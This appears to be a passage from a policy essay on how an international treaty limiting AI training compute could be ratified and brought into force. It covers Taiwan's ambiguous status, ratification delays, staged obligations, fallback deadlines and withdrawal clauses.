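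Chip ownership is weak evidence of who trains frontier models. Epoch AI notes that most frontier developers don't own the chips they use, and thinks that most AI compute probably doesn't go to the leading laboratories. A country could have a large share of compute because its companies use it for advertising or video recommendations. That compute would still matter for a training cap, since its owners could switch many of the chips to training, though the speed of the switch would vary between data centres.

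### Taiwan cannot simply ratify

Taiwan makes most of the chips an AI treaty would restrict, but most governments don't recognise it as a state. It lost China's seat at the United Nations to the government in Beijing in 1971, and the Secretary-General does not accept its ratifications. If a capability list named "every State that manufactures advanced AI chips", Taiwan would probably not count.

A weighted threshold would make the dispute worse. According to World Trade Atlas, BACI, a widely used trade dataset, includes Taiwan's exports under "Other Asia" instead of listing them separately. An annex of national shares would have to specify more clearly where Taiwan's production counts. Beijing would insist that it counted as China's, and if shares were measured by chip manufacture, that would raise China's to more than 90 per cent. The United States would be very unlikely to accept that rule.

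Other agreements include Taiwan without settling its status. The 2000 convention on tuna and other migratory fish in the western and central Pacific allows a "fishing entity" to accept its rules through a separate written instrument. Taiwan did so under the name Chinese Taipei, and takes part in decisions of the convention's commission. But fishing entities could do this only after the convention was in force, so Taiwan's acceptance didn't count towards the threshold. The IAEA has also inspected Taiwan's nuclear facilities for more than fifty years, under an arrangement that involves the United States.

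An AI treaty could borrow from both by having a "chip-producing entity" accept inspections after the treaty enters into force. If the treaty needed China's ratification, Beijing would have to agree to this arrangement, and it might demand a say over how inspectors dealt with TSMC. A rule naming only the United States and China would at least let negotiators settle Taiwan's role separately from the conditions for entry into force.

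### Ratification is slower than AI progress

The Paris Agreement entered into force in less than 11 months, which was quick for a treaty with so many parties. If AI compute kept growing 2.5-fold a year, it would more than double in that time. It would grow about fifty-fold in the 51 months that the Chemical Weapons Convention took to enter into force. Growth is unlikely to stay so fast for so long, but even much slower growth would leave a treaty's figures out of date before it took effect.

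The limit on training would also weaken. As algorithms and data improve, developers can build a more capable model with the same compute. Scher and colleagues accept that models trained at their limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations could be "potentially much more" capable by the time an agreement took effect. Negotiators could let the treaty's council reset the limit on the day of entry into force. Parliaments would then have to ratify without knowing the exact figure, so they would probably want the treaty to set a minimum and a maximum for it.

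Each ratification the treaty requires adds to the risk of delay. Finke assumes an agreement among 33 governments, those of China and the members of NATO. If all of them had to ratify before it took effect, any one could delay it. When Sweden applied to join NATO in 2022, every member had to approve, and objections from Turkey and Hungary delayed its entry until March 2024.

Domestic politics can be just as slow. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and AI regulation is likely to be near the top of their agenda, according to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026). A treaty would still need two-thirds of the Senate, so it could not pass without Republican votes.

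### Obligations in stages

Instead of splitting the agreement into separate treaties, negotiators could divide a single treaty into stages. Scher and colleagues include a staged plan that builds up gradually from present conditions to their full agreement. Each stage could have its own entry-into-force rule:

> Part I (registration of data centres and practice inspections) shall enter into force on the twentieth ratification. Part II (limits on training) shall enter into force thirty days after both the United States of America and the People's Republic of China have ratified.

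The first stage could produce the register that a weighted threshold lacks, and show whether inspectors can find the chips that governments declare.

A first stage without the United States or China would provide much less information, because most of the machines are in those two countries. The first stage could also become a substitute for the second, as governments took credit for inspections while continuing to race. Negotiators could reduce this risk by making Part I expire after three years unless Part II was in force by then. But the parties might not let it expire, since they would probably want to keep a register that worked.

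### Deadlines with a fallback rule

A fallback rule relaxes the threshold if the treaty has not met it by a certain date, but relaxing the wrong condition could discourage states from ratifying. If the clause stopped requiring China's ratification after two years, China could wait for the deadline and leave the United States bound by a treaty China had not joined. The US Senate would foresee this and might refuse to approve the treaty.

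It would be safer to relax only the requirement for other countries:

> This Agreement shall enter into force once the United States of America, the People's Republic of China and twenty other States have ratified it. If this condition is not met within eighteen months of opening for signature, ratification by the United States of America and the People's Republic of China shall suffice.

The other countries would then have 18 months to bargain, but they could not block the agreement forever. They might fairly object that the two powers could exclude them just by waiting. Negotiators could address this by guaranteeing seats on the treaty's council to other countries that ratified before the deadline.

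If a treaty has a longer list of states that must ratify, those that have ratified could decide case by case which missing states to proceed without. The nuclear test ban's conferences lack this power. An AI treaty could let a conference held after two years excuse any listed state except the United States and China, if those two agreed. A minor chip-making country then could not hold up the treaty, and neither the United States nor China would have to accept limits that the other had refused.

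A deadline could also make the treaty lapse unless both powers ratified it within, say, three years. Other governments would then know when they could stop waiting and negotiate something else. The deadline might put useful pressure on a power that wanted the treaty but kept postponing its decision, though a power that opposed the treaty could let the time run out.

### Revising the list

A list of AI powers drawn up in 2026 could be badly out of date by 2029. Negotiators could revise it every year by a fixed test, such as the size of each country's largest data centre. But each country added before entry into force would create a new veto, as the break-up of the Soviet Union did for START I. A country might build or host a large data centre partly to get on the list.

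One solution is to let revisions to the list of required ratifiers remove states but not add them until the treaty is in force. A newcomer could still ratify, and the treaty could offer it a council seat, but the treaty could enter into force without it. The United States and China could remain on the list whatever their measured shares, so China would not lose its place because of American export controls.

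After entry into force, the parties would need protection if a newcomer stayed out. The Vienna Convention lets a party withdraw after a fundamental change of circumstances, and Finke suggests that an outsider's realistic chance of overtaking the parties might qualify. That argument would be hard to win, because the rule covers only changes that the parties did not foresee, and people drafting AI treaties already discuss this one. An explicit right to withdraw in the treaty itself would be better.

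Finke recommends a withdrawal period of four months, about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre. The If Anyone Builds It draft requires 12 months, long enough for an outsider to build such a data centre and start training. But a shorter period makes it easier for a party to leave for bad reasons. The parties could instead suspend the cap together once inspectors or intelligence agencies confirmed that an outsider had passed it, much as the London Naval Treaty let its three main parties build more ships if an outsider threatened one of them.

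Regular reviews would give the parties a less drastic choice. Finke proposes a fixed initial period, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the limits. If that period began at entry into force, slow ratification would not shorten it. He also warns that if companies were confident the limits would end, they could use the period to prepare to expand, for example by stockpiling chips, so the parties might need to restrict data-centre construction as well as training.
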